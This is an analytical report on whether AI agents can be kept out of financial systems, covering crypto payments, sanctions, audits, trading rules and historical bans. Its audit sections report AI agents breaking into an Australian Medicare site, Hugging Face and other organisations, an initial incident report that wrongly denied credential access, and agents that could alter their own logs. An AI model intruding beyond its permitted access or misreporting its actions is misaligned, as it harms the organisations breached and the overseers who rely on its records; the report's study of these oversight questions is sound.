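Identity checks add the least trouble where people already have to prove who they are, such as when they open a bank account. A more thorough check there would take most honest customers a few minutes every few years, while a check at every login could take hours in total. A customer could still let an agent use the account afterwards, but the bank would have a better chance of knowing whom to ask about the agent's activity.

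## Whether agents can be paid outside the banking system

An ownerless agent would normally fail a bank's identity check, but it doesn't need a bank to hold money. A program can send and receive digital tokens on a blockchain, a shared record of balances that many computers keep in agreement. Tokens make little difference to user-directed agents, whose users already have cards and bank accounts. But they may be the only money that an agent nobody controls can hold without using someone else's identity.

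### A wallet is a secret key

A blockchain records how many tokens belong to each address. A crypto wallet holds a secret key rather than the tokens themselves. The key is a very large random number that lets whoever has it sign transfers from an address. The computers that run the network check that the signature matches the address and that the balance is large enough. They don't check who signed, and a program's signature looks the same as a person's.

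*The Agent Economy* bases its case on the fact that whoever generates a key immediately has an address, without needing approval from a government or company. Gong contrasts this with regulated finance, where software can't become a customer on its own because somebody has to open the account, pass the identity checks and accept liability.

Many agents with wallets are less independent than this suggests. *SoK* describes agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, that either control their wallet's key directly or have permission to sign with it. Whoever gave that permission can presumably take it back. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that some platforms hold the wallets of all their users' agents and fund them from a single pool. Such a platform can refuse a payment much as a bank can.

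### What one payment depends on

Agents mostly pay in stablecoins, chiefly USDC, a token that the American company Circle issues and promises to redeem for a dollar. An agent buying a five-cent weather forecast, for example, could pay through x402, a protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase started. The agent requests the forecast, and the website replies with a price and a payment address. The agent signs an authorisation for five cents of USDC. A company called a facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network's fee, and the website sends the forecast.

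The fee for buying the forecast by card would be six times the forecast's price, because Stripe's standard American fee is 2.9% plus 30 cents (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Web4 Agent Economy*). Honest agents therefore have a good reason to use tokens, and banning agents from holding them would stop some harmless trade.

The payment still depends on several companies. Circle can block an address, which freezes the USDC there, as it did in August 2022 to addresses that the US Treasury had just sanctioned. But somebody has to identify the agent's wallet first. The facilitator could also refuse to submit the payment, or the network could leave it out. The website's owner probably has bills to pay in dollars, and needs an exchange to convert the tokens.

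These services are concentrated. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that USDC made up 98.8% of the dollar volume of x402 on Ethereum-compatible blockchains, and that three facilitators together handled 71% of x402 activity. Circle, which issues USDC, could therefore freeze nearly all the money that agents currently spend this way on those blockchains. It couldn't freeze ether, the Ethereum network's own currency, because ether has no issuer. But ether's price moves a lot, which makes it awkward for an agent that has to pay a fixed monthly bill.

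### Whether tokens defeat exclusion

*The Agent Economy* describes a closed loop in which agents would earn tokens and spend them on the computing power and electricity they need to keep running. Chip owners would list their chips on a blockchain, and agents would bid for time on them. A smart contract (a program stored on a blockchain) would hold each payment until it received proof that the seller had done the work. Neither side would have to sue the other, so a seller would have less reason to refuse an agent that no one is responsible for.

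This could work for a calculation that another program can check. It seems much less useful for a delivery of oranges, because a smart contract can't verify that the oranges arrived without relying on somebody's report. The paper proposes these markets but doesn't measure whether any existing one could support an agent.

Denton replies that most procurement and hiring still involve regulated finance, so the exchanges that convert tokens into ordinary money remain chokepoints. He adds that even decentralised networks tend to concentrate around a few exchanges and issuers. The x402 figures support this. He limits his claim to the present and accepts that crypto could become more decentralised.

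However, an exchange's checks apply to whoever sells the tokens, not to the agent that paid with them. If a server company takes $100 in USDC from an ownerless agent and then sells the tokens, the exchange knows the company but may not know who the company's customer was. The check keeps the agent out only if somebody also requires the company to refuse such customers. An exchange is therefore a good place to enforce a rule about sellers.

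Tokens also make payments easier to observe in some ways. Bank transfers aren't public, but anyone can look up every USDC payment between two addresses. They can't see who controls the addresses.

### What agents actually buy

Counts like Allium's 68.3 million agent payments in a quarter are poor evidence of an agent economy, because operators can inflate them by paying themselves. Such payments can cost almost nothing, since facilitators cover the network fees, and they can move a service up some public rankings, which list services by number of payments.

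Ling and colleagues tried to separate real purchases from other payments. They studied x402 payments made from September 2025 to June 2026 on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched. They traced where each payer's money came from and where the recipient sent it afterwards. They treated the payers and the recipient as linked if the same source had funded a group of wallets that all paid that recipient. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million.

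| What the trail shows | Share of payments | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% | $23.9 million |
| The payer and recipient belong to one linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% | $7.4 million |
| No link found between payer and recipient | 15.0% | 29.1% | $12.8 million |

Three wallets account for most of the self-payments. In November 2025 they paid themselves 27 million times in about two weeks, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. Another operator, lnpay, sent 31.6 million payments from 337 wallets to its own address and returned 98% of the money to whoever had funded the wallets. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in network fees, which the facilitators would pay.

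Ling and colleagues found no link between payer and recipient for $12.8 million of the payments, but only $187,861 of that went to services listed in Coinbase's catalogue for agents. They therefore put the value of real purchases between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The higher figure includes payments within linked groups, because a platform might use them to record purchases by real customers. The lower figure could be too high, since the researchers may have missed some links.

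The lower sales figure, $187,861, comes to about $670 a day across all the listed services. Luna, the agent that runs a shop in San Francisco, used about $4,000 worth of Anthropic's model a month. Assuming no other costs, the lower figure would have covered the model bills of about five such agents over the same period, and the higher figure, $20.3 million, would have covered about 550.

Jin and colleagues found 11.6 million payments on Base in the 30 days to early August 2026, worth $639,049 in total and 5.5 cents on average. They counted five sellers for every buyer and took this as a sign of a broad market. But they didn't exclude payments between linked wallets, and they counted all 84,314 addresses that received money as sellers. In June, Ling and colleagues found only 811 distinct recipients behind all the Base services in the catalogue, so most of the 84,314 addresses probably don't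 belong to shops in any ordinary sense.

It is also unclear how many of these payments came from AI agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other authorised transfer of USDC, so a simple script could have made it. Ling and colleagues found that frequent customers of the listed services mostly paid at particular times of day, whereas the self-paying wallets were active around the clock. This suggests that much of the real demand follows people's daily routines, as it would if people were using the agents or had set them to work.

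Agents may buy more through other protocols. *SoK* considered the Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, more mature than x402 in early 2026. But x402 is the only protocol whose payments researchers can observe on a large scale.

### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

Nobody has yet tried to cut agents off from tokens, but the United States tried to stop people from using Tornado Cash, blockchain software that hides where money came from. Many people deposit the same amount into a pool, and each later withdraws it to a new address, so an observer can't easily match deposits to withdrawals. In 2020 the developers gave up the ability to change or stop the software's smart contracts. On 8 August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, alleging that people had used it to launder more than $7 billion.

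The software kept working, but people used it far less. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a New York Fed staff report, found that average weekly deposits on Ethereum fell from 1,184 to 307, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, found that use fell by more than 90% within a month on each of three blockchains. The analytics firm Chainalysis estimated that the money flowing in fell by 68% in 30 days, according to Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*.

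Researchers disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that three of the four Ethereum pools held more on average after the sanctions than before, and only the pool for the largest deposits held less. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools lost more than two-thirds of their value within 18 months. The results may differ partly because Brownworth and colleagues averaged over a period that began in January 2020, when the pools were new, while Cristodaro and colleagues seem to measure from near the peak. But the two groups also disagree about 2023, when only Brownworth and colleagues saw money return.

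Companies that ran services around the software seem to have caused most of the drop. The main websites for using it went offline, some exchanges blocked transactions with the sanctioned addresses, and popular wallet programs hid the software or displayed warnings. A determined user could still reach the contracts directly.

The firms that assemble Ethereum transactions into blocks, called builders, could have excluded Tornado Cash transactions, but for a year many didn't. In August 2023 a court upheld the sanctions on Tornado Cash, and by the end of that month builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including its transactions. The transactions still went through because Titan, a builder with about a tenth of the market, continued to accept them. As with resellers of computing power, one willing supplier was enough. Brownworth and colleagues found that blocks with these transactions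 earned lower fees, so they think the builders that kept including them did so on principle.

An agent's payments are harder to stop than the use of Tornado Cash in one respect and easier in another. A Tornado Cash user who is alone in a pool has no privacy, so when some users left, the others had less reason to stay, and this probably made the sanctions more effective. An agent can pay for a server whether or not others do the same. But the server company has to accept its money, and a company is easier to threaten than a smart contract.

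The evidence has other limits. US sanctions mostly bind Americans, so some use would have continued even if every American had obeyed. Researchers also can't tell how many users moved to other services. A drop of 70% to 90% is a large success against money laundering, but it would do little to stop a dangerous agent among the remaining users.

### What the courts decided

On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit appeals court ruled against the Treasury in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that the law lets the Treasury block "property". The judges decided that smart contracts nobody can change are not property, because nobody controls them or can stop others from using them.

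The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. Cristodaro and colleagues mention a limited recovery in their abstract, but the paper's weekly figures show no clear recovery on any of the three blockchains. Their data end in June 2025, so users had only three months to return. The sanctions had lasted two and a half years and may have done damage that lifting them couldn't quickly repair.

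The ruling probably doesn't protect an AI agent, even one that nobody owns. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* argues that the reasoning wouldn't apply where an organisation keeps some control over its service, and most agents run on a server that somebody can switch off. The tokens in an agent's wallet also look much more like property than Tornado Cash did, since whoever has the key can stop everyone else from spending them. A better argument for protecting an ownerless agent might be that this sanctions law covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, which may not include an agent that belongs to nobody.

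### Who has to check

American anti-money-laundering law places duties on firms, regardless of whether a person or a program holds a wallet's key. An exchange, or a company that keeps tokens for its customers, has to identify those customers. Under 2019 guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, somebody who uses their own wallet to buy things for themselves is not a money transmitter and so doesn't have to register as one. The owner of a delegated agent that buys weather forecasts would presumably be in the same position. If the agent moved money on behalf of strangers, its owner might have to register, but an agent without an owner has nobody who could.

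The GENIUS Act, a stablecoin law that Congress passed in July 2025, takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. It will require issuers to run anti-money-laundering programmes, identify their account holders, and be technically able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. But account holders are only the people and firms that deal with the issuer directly. An agent that receives USDC from a customer and spends it on a server may never have an account with its issuer, Circle.

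European rules go slightly further. Since the end of 2024, exchanges have had to verify a customer's claim to own a wallet when the customer moves more than €1,000 between that wallet and the exchange. An ownerless agent couldn't pass this check in its own name, but it wouldn't face the check if it only paid other wallets.

An agent with its own wallet can hold and spend tokens without anyone checking who is behind it, as long as it avoids exchanges. Issuers can still freeze its tokens once someone gives them the wallet's address and a reason to freeze it.

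### What tokens can buy

An agent with only tokens could buy some data and online services today, though fewer than Coinbase's catalogue lists. In June 2026 the catalogue had 25,163 services on Base, but two sources had mass-produced 77% of the listings. When Ling and colleagues contacted the 910 websites behind the catalogue, only 474 replied with a working request for payment.

Jin and colleagues examined wallets linked to agents that offer tools to other agents. They couldn't classify more than half of the transactions. Of the rest, about two-thirds moved tokens or gave permission to move them, and nearly a third were trades of one token for another. Although people may operate some of the wallets, much of the activity seems to involve tokens rather than goods.

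Physical goods and staff are harder to pay for with tokens. A shopkeeper or house painter who accepts tokens has to convert them into ordinary money to pay the rent, and most have little reason to bother when other customers pay by card.

To keep running, an agent needs computing power above all, and it can buy at least some with crypto tokens, as Automaton's agents do when they pay for their servers from a crypto wallet. It is unclear how much more an agent could buy this way. The model is also likely to cost more than the server. An agent that pays for a commercial model in tokens still depends on the model's developer, and running an open-weight model instead may require more expensive machines. The companies that rent out those machines buy chips and electricity with ordinary money, so a regulator could find most of them and tell them to check their customers.

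The agent would also have to earn the tokens. Suppose its model and server cost $550 a month. At the average payment Jin and colleagues found, it would need 10,000 sales a month to break even. Half of the recipients in the catalogue that had ever received a payment had earned less than $4 in total. For now, finding customers seems to be a bigger problem for such an agent than not having a bank account.

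## What audits and transaction monitoring can catch

An agent that passes an identity check, or avoids one by paying in tokens, may still leave records. People could examine those records later or monitor the agent while it trades. The word "audit" covers several different checks, and a check that can detect a badly tested model might never detect a missing $900.

### The developer, the agent and the payment

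Imagine that an agent running a small online shop pays a $900 invoice from a supplier that doesn't exist.

An audit of the developer would examine the model the agent runs on. An outside assessor might find that the model paid false invoices in 3% of the developer's own tests, and a cautious shopkeeper could then insist on approving new suppliers herself. The assessor wouldn't learn that this shop had lost $900, or even that the shop existed.

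An audit of the agent would rely on its logs. A good log might show that the agent read the invoice on Tuesday, found no matching order, and paid anyway because its permission covered invoices of up to $1,000. Financial regulators usually require detailed transaction records, and *SoK* argues that an agent's records would have to include the reasoning behind each transaction. This is difficult because nobody can fully trace how a model gets from what it reads to what it does, and the explanation it writes may not be the real cause. Payment protocols also keep some records, which can help establish that the agent paid $900 and what it requested in return, but not why it accepted the invoice.

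The shop's bank can do the third check, transaction monitoring, without the shop's help. It sees $900 going to a company the shop has never paid, and it can hold the payment while somebody phones the owner. The bank probably can't see the invoice or the agent's instructions. Still, monitoring may be the check most likely to save the money, since auditors often arrive months later.

Another problem with logs is that whoever runs the agent normally keeps them. A dishonest owner could delete incriminating entries, and an agent with access to its own records could alter them. *SoK* therefore recommends logs in which any later change leaves a trace. It also recommends linking each agent to its beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the business, and adding up the agent's payments over time, because a fraudster could otherwise split $50,000 into payments that each look too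 small to matter.

### Trading algorithms and the brokers who answer for them

Stock markets are probably the closest existing example of letting software participate under supervision. Trading programs place orders without a person approving each one, and Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to negotiate with one another similarly, at speeds too fast for people to follow.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US markets fell by more than 5% within minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates them, had already proposed a rule on automated trading that January because it was worried about "naked" access. Under this arrangement, a broker let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier. The broker was legally responsible for every order but might not know the orders existed.

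The SEC's final rule *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) gives an example of how much a faulty algorithm can order in a short time. The algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Since July 2011, brokers' systems have therefore had to check orders before they reach the exchange and block any that exceed a preset credit limit or look like mistakes. Brokers generally have to control these checks themselves and can't just accept a customer's promise to be careful. They must review the checks every year, and the chief executive has to certify that the checks comply with the rule.

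The European Union puts more emphasis on labelling. Its law, as quoted by RegTech Intelligence, requires exchange members to flag orders generated by algorithms, the algorithms used and the people who initiated the orders. *Identification of the relevant parties*, an article that Britain kept after leaving the EU, requires exchanges to record which person or algorithm made the investment decision behind each order. The records can therefore name software as the decision-maker, but only if it is "within" a member firm. Exchanges must also let members test their algorithms and must be able to slow the flow of orders, according to *MiFID II MiFIR series*, a summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

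India's rules are closer to what a register of consumer agents might look like, because they cover programs that ordinary investors use. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from SEBI, the country's securities regulator, requires the exchange to approve each algorithm and give it an identifier that all its orders must carry. If the algorithm malfunctions, the exchange can stop every order with that identifier without stopping the investor's other orders. The broker is the principal, and the company that supplies the algorithm acts for the broker. An investor can connect only with her own access key, from an internet address that the broker has approved.

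An investor who writes her own program has to register it only if it sends more than a set number of orders per second. Once it is registered, she can share it only with her spouse, dependent children and dependent parents. The threshold spares hobbyists a lot of paperwork, but a similar one for AI agents would exempt an agent that trades slowly for years.

SEBI applies stricter rules to "black box" algorithms, whose logic users can't see. The supplier has to register as a research analyst, keep a detailed report on each algorithm, and register it as a new algorithm whenever its logic changes. An agent built on a large AI model would presumably count as a black box. If every model update changed the agent's logic, the supplier might have to register the same agent several times a year.

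SEBI announced the system in February 2025 and planned to start it that August. Most brokers weren't ready, and SEBI postponed full application to April 2026 (SEBI, 2025). That was 14 months after the announcement, even though the system covered only a few licensed firms in one industry that already had a regulator and central exchanges.

### Whether the trading rules worked

Orders under these rules are fairly easy to trace to a firm, but there is less evidence that the rules prevent accidents. In August 2012, a year after US brokers had to start complying, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software. The orders were soon known to be Knight's, and in 2013 the SEC fined the firm $12 million for inadequate checks, in its first case under the rule.

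Even poor checks can limit the damage. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created a $444 billion order. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator that fined the bank in 2024, Citigroup's systems blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the order.

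Deliberate wrongdoing can take much longer to recognise. Navinder Sarao used an automated trading program at his parents' house near London, and American prosecutors did not charge him with contributing to the flash crash until April 2015. His name was available because he had traded through licensed brokers, but recognising what his orders were for and building a case took nearly five years.

These cases can't show how many accidents the rules prevented. That would be hard to estimate even with good data, because exchanges introduced better trading halts at about the same time.

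The trading rules all rely on a licensed broker. An exchange accepts orders only from its members, and a member that lets faulty software through can lose its money or its licence. An online shop, by contrast, accepts orders from anyone with a card. The company that provides an agent's digital wallet might be the nearest equivalent to a broker, if it were legally responsible for everything the agent bought. A user-directed or delegated agent could get such a wallet through its principal. But an agent that generates its own key on a blockchain doesn't need a wallet company, so nobody would be in the broker's position.

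### How much criminal money banks stop

Banks have monitored payments for money laundering for decades. They compare each customer's transactions with what they expect from that customer and report suspicious ones to the authorities. If monitoring worked well against criminals, who also try to look ordinary, that would be some reason to expect it to work against unwanted agents.

The usual estimates suggest that anti-money-laundering controls catch very little criminal money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime's *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011) put the money laundered worldwide in 2009 at about $1.6 trillion, and estimated that authorities probably seized or froze less than 1% of it, most likely about 0.2%. Europol's *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) estimated that authorities in the EU froze about 2.2% of criminal proceeds and finally confiscated 1.1%. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money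 laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) estimated that the controls affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that businesses spend over a hundred times as much on compliance as authorities recover.

All these percentages divide an amount that authorities can count by an estimate, because criminals don't disclose the true total. Moderate errors in the estimate still leave the percentages tiny. The UN office's range for laundered money was 2.1% to 4% of world output, or roughly $1.2 trillion to $2.3 trillion. If authorities seized $3.2 billion, they got between 0.14% and 0.26% of it.

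More importantly, the amount of money seized is a poor measure of what monitoring achieves. A bank may correctly report a payment that the police never follow up. The controls may also deter crimes or make them less profitable. A criminal who pays a professional launderer 10% of the proceeds loses 50 times as much in fees as the 0.2% that authorities seize on average. Launderers would presumably charge less if banks stopped checking. Compliance costs are also uncertain, because the estimates come largely from surveys of businesses, and banks would do some of the checks anyway to protect themselves from fraud.

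So the estimates are good evidence that monitoring doesn't keep criminals out of the financial system, but weak evidence of how much it hinders them. Monitoring may be even less effective against agents, because it is meant to find money that comes from crime or moves in a strange way. It would probably catch an agent that empties a customer's account at three in the morning, but it might miss an ownerless agent that sells weather forecasts and pays $550 a month for its model and server, since those payments don't look criminal.

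### How banks watch their own agents

Banks can watch agents much more closely when they run the agents themselves. Several large and mid-sized US banks tightened controls on their own agents in late 2026, according to a November report in Hindustan Times that relied on unnamed banking and industry sources. They were reacting to OpenAI's agents breaking into other companies' systems that summer, though none of the banks had suffered an incident of its own.

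The banks gave agents fewer credentials, limited how long they could run and how much work they could do, and separated them more firmly from critical systems. The banks also moved passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, so that an agent couldn't alter the evidence of what it had done. One source said banks need to record which systems an agent used, what it did there and whether a person approved it.

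Other measures were less advanced. Banks were still studying how to detect an agent using an employee's credentials, and reviewing kill switches that would disconnect an agent and find any processes it had started. Some were testing backups for jobs such as loan processing and fraud detection, in case they had to switch an agent off.

The bank is about as well placed to audit an agent as anyone could be, because it owns the computers, issues the passwords, keeps the logs and answers to a regulator. Even so, it isn't sure it could tell one of its agents from one of its employees. A bank has none of these advantages with Muse or Comet, which may be partly why it would rather keep them out. But the controls show that banks already know how to issue the limited credentials that customers' agents lack.

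### New duties on developers

Governments have recently concentrated on AI developers. Illinois will require audits of them from 2028, and California will have a registry of AI auditors. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord with President Trump. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* and Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs*.

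Such audits could improve many agents at once, because thousands of businesses may use the same model. They could also reveal whether a company keeps usable logs and reads them. A registry might reduce careless certification if the state removed auditors who approved everything, but a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor will still tend to prefer a lenient one.

An auditor of OpenAI wouldn't normally examine what a shop in Ohio had told its agent to do. Audits are also less useful for open-weight models. A developer can have a model audited before releasing it, but anyone who downloads the files can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the audit no longer describes the model they are running.

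### How long the laboratories took to notice

A developer has better records of its own agents than any shop or bank does, so it should find problems about as quickly as anyone can be expected to. In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and messages the government released to parliament.

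| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the website | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the intrusion by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Agency staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

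OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the intrusion and another four to report it. Even if the company had found it on the first day, the same reporting delay would have left the agency waiting about a month. OpenAI emailed the report to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours.

OpenAI had apparently kept the necessary records, but it reviewed them only after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The review covered billions of test and training runs, too many to read by hand.

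The first report, the September email, also wrongly said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. OpenAI later said, in a statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), that the agent had retrieved internal files and credentials and written files to the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. The review also found that agents had retrieved statistics and some technical information, but no personal records, from three other Australian agencies.

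Services Australia didn't notice the intrusion either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay but also said investigators would ask why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI has since apologised. Its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

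Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Senator Sanders's office put the delay at nearly two weeks, perhaps because it counted from when the agents first got onto the internet. Anthropic revealed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. That report doesn't establish when Anthropic first knew.

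A few incidents can't show how long detection typically takes, and these include only intrusions that somebody eventually found. The agents were also being tested, some with fewer safeguards than public products have. A company might watch paying customers' agents more carefully, or less carefully if it has promised those customers privacy.

As in the SEC's arithmetic, the amount an agent can spend before anyone notices is roughly its daily spending multiplied by the delay in days. With a cap of $1,000 a day and a delay of 54 days, it could lose at most $54,000. Without a cap, it could empty the account on the first day. Limits that take effect before a payment therefore matter more when detection is slow. In the Australian case, such limits would not have stopped the agent, and a bank monitoring payments would not have detected it, because it didn't buy anything.

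### Who can be audited

Audits suit delegated agents best, because a business that lets an agent run its shop has a bank account, tax records and an owner with something to lose. An auditor can ask the owner for the agent's logs, compare them with the payments, and treat missing logs as a warning sign. These audits are expensive for a small shop, so regulators would probably check a sample or concentrate on riskier businesses.

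An audit of a user-directed agent would naturally focus on the company that provides it. Nobody would audit a single television purchase, but an auditor could examine a sample of Muse's orders to find out how often it exceeded its instructions. Shoppers can catch some of these errors themselves, since they will usually notice when the wrong television arrives.

An abandoned agent is harder to deal with, because the records may lead to an owner who has forgotten about it, moved abroad or died. An auditor could still recommend that a bank or server company suspend the agent, but nobody would be there to explain what it had been doing.

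An auditor of an ownerless agent has nobody to ask for the logs or penalise for refusing. The agent might produce logs itself, but the auditor would have little reason to trust them, and no owner could fix any problems the auditor found. The agent's token payments may be public, but they don't show what it is trying to do.

The auditor can still examine the firms that supply the agent. If the agent uses a commercial model, the developer has records of its requests. If it runs an open-weight model on a rented machine, the server company may have only a wallet address and a record of monthly payments. An audit could establish whether that company knows who its customers are, and a regulator could penalise the company if it doesn't.

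## Whether a ban can hold against demand and across borders

A regulator can penalise a careless server company only within its own jurisdiction, and if enough people want what the company sells, somebody abroad will probably offer it. Governments met the same problem when they tried to stop alcohol, online gambling and cryptocurrency mining. Those cases give some idea of how far a ban can reduce something people want, and for how long, though they can't settle what would happen with AI agents.

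### Mining in China

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to solve puzzles and win new coins. In September 2019, China had 75.53% of the miners' combined computing power, called the hash rate, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021). Its share had already fallen to 46% by April 2021 (Fortune, 2021), before the government banned mining that June.

The figures for the next few months come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), and the latest ones come from Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026). Philpot works for a company that sells services to miners.

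| Share of world hash rate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | 46% | 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| **United States** | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| **Kazakhstan** | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | about 1.6% |
| **Russia** | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

The figure of zero for China is almost certainly too low. The Cambridge researchers relied on mining pools, groups of miners who share their winnings, to report where their members were, and miners can hide their location by sending traffic through another country. In August 2021, Germany and Ireland each appeared to have more than 4% of the world's mining, though there was little or no evidence that the machines existed. China's reported share then jumped from zero to 22.3% in September. Nobody could have built that much capacity in a month, so the researchers think many miners in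 China had never stopped and were now less worried about hiding.

The world total is much harder to disguise, and it fell by 38% in June 2021. If China still had its April share and nothing changed elsewhere, about five-sixths of Chinese mining stopped. That is a large drop, but the ban reduced the Chinese mining that researchers could see by even more.

By December the world's hash rate had almost fully recovered, largely because miners had moved abroad. Whether the ban failed depends on its purpose. China's government was worried about its own financial stability and energy use, which mining in Texas doesn't threaten. For a government worried about mining anywhere in the world, the ban would have reduced it for only about six months.

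Miners also came back to China. *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, a November 2025 Reuters report, describes them using electricity that the remote province of Xinjiang couldn't send elsewhere, and spare capacity in data centres that local governments had overbuilt. China still allows companies to make and sell mining machines. Canaan, a large manufacturer, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024.

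China's share is now about a quarter of what it was just before the ban, so the ban seems to have had a lasting effect. But China's computing power has not fallen. Philpot estimates it at 115 exahashes (quintillions of calculations) a second, compared with about 92 before the ban, which was 46% of a world total of roughly 200. Newer machines do more calculations for the same electricity, so China may well have fewer machines than before.

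### Alcohol in the United States

From 1920 to 1933 the US Constitution forbade people to make, sell or transport alcoholic drinks, though not to drink them. There were no published figures for illegal sales, so Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated consumption from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They found that consumption first fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% of that level within several years.

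Alcohol consumption was almost the same just after Prohibition ended as just before it ended, and took about another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level. This suggests that by the early 1930s the law was no longer reducing drinking much. Changed habits or the Depression might explain why people were still drinking less than in the 1910s.

The size of Prohibition's effect on drinking is uncertain. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that it was modest and that Prohibition might have increased drinking. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis, a liver disease, by about 10–20%. Cirrhosis mostly affects heavy drinkers, so this result is weak evidence of how Prohibition affected light drinkers.

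One possible reason Miron gives for a ban's small effect on prices is that illegal sellers also avoid taxes and regulations. This may also apply to agents, since somebody who runs an unregistered agent would save the cost of registration, insurance and audits. If those costs were high, an illegal agent could be cheaper to run than a legal one.

### Payments to gambling websites

Online gambling is a closer parallel, because the United States tried to stop it at a chokepoint. The gambling sites were all abroad, so the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 restricted banks from sending them money. PartyGaming, which was listed on the London Stock Exchange, announced that it would stop taking American players before the president had signed the law. According to Gambling and the Law, every other publicly traded gambling company followed, and investors in such companies lost $8 billion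 in a day. Some large private companies, including PokerStars and Full Tilt, kept taking American players.

The share of Americans aged 18 to 22 who gambled online every week fell from 5.8% in 2006 to 1.5% in 2007, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Card Playing Down Among College-Age Youth; Internet Gambling Also Declines* (2007). The survey's director gave the new law some of the credit. But weekly card playing for money among men of that age fell by about the same proportion, from 16.3% to 4.4%, and a law about bank transfers wouldn't stop friends from playing poker in person. A fad for poker was probably ending, so the law may deserve much less credit than the drop in online gambling suggests.

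The Annenberg Public Policy Center noted that young people could still get around the law in 2008 by using third-party payment systems. The share of men aged 18 to 22 who gambled online at least once a month rose from 4.4% in 2008 to 16.0% in 2010, according to the center's *Internet Gambling Grows Among Male Youth Ages 18 to 22*, but weekly use stayed at about 3%. Perhaps the restrictions still discouraged frequent gambling, or perhaps the newcomers weren't very interested.

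Some payments got through because banks didn't know what they were for. Ira Rubin, who processed payments for three of the largest poker companies, admitted disguising hundreds of millions of dollars of poker transactions as sales of clothing, jewellery and other goods, according to *Payment Processor for Online Poker Companies Pleads Guilty*, a press release from federal prosecutors in New York. A bank trying to refuse payments to or from agents would have the same difficulty if an agent's payments looked like an ordinary shop's.

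In April 2011, four and a half years after the law took effect, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York acted against the companies themselves. It charged the people behind the three largest, seized the companies' domain names and sued for billions of dollars. It could do this only because the companies had owners, brands and famous web addresses.

### Technologies that people held back

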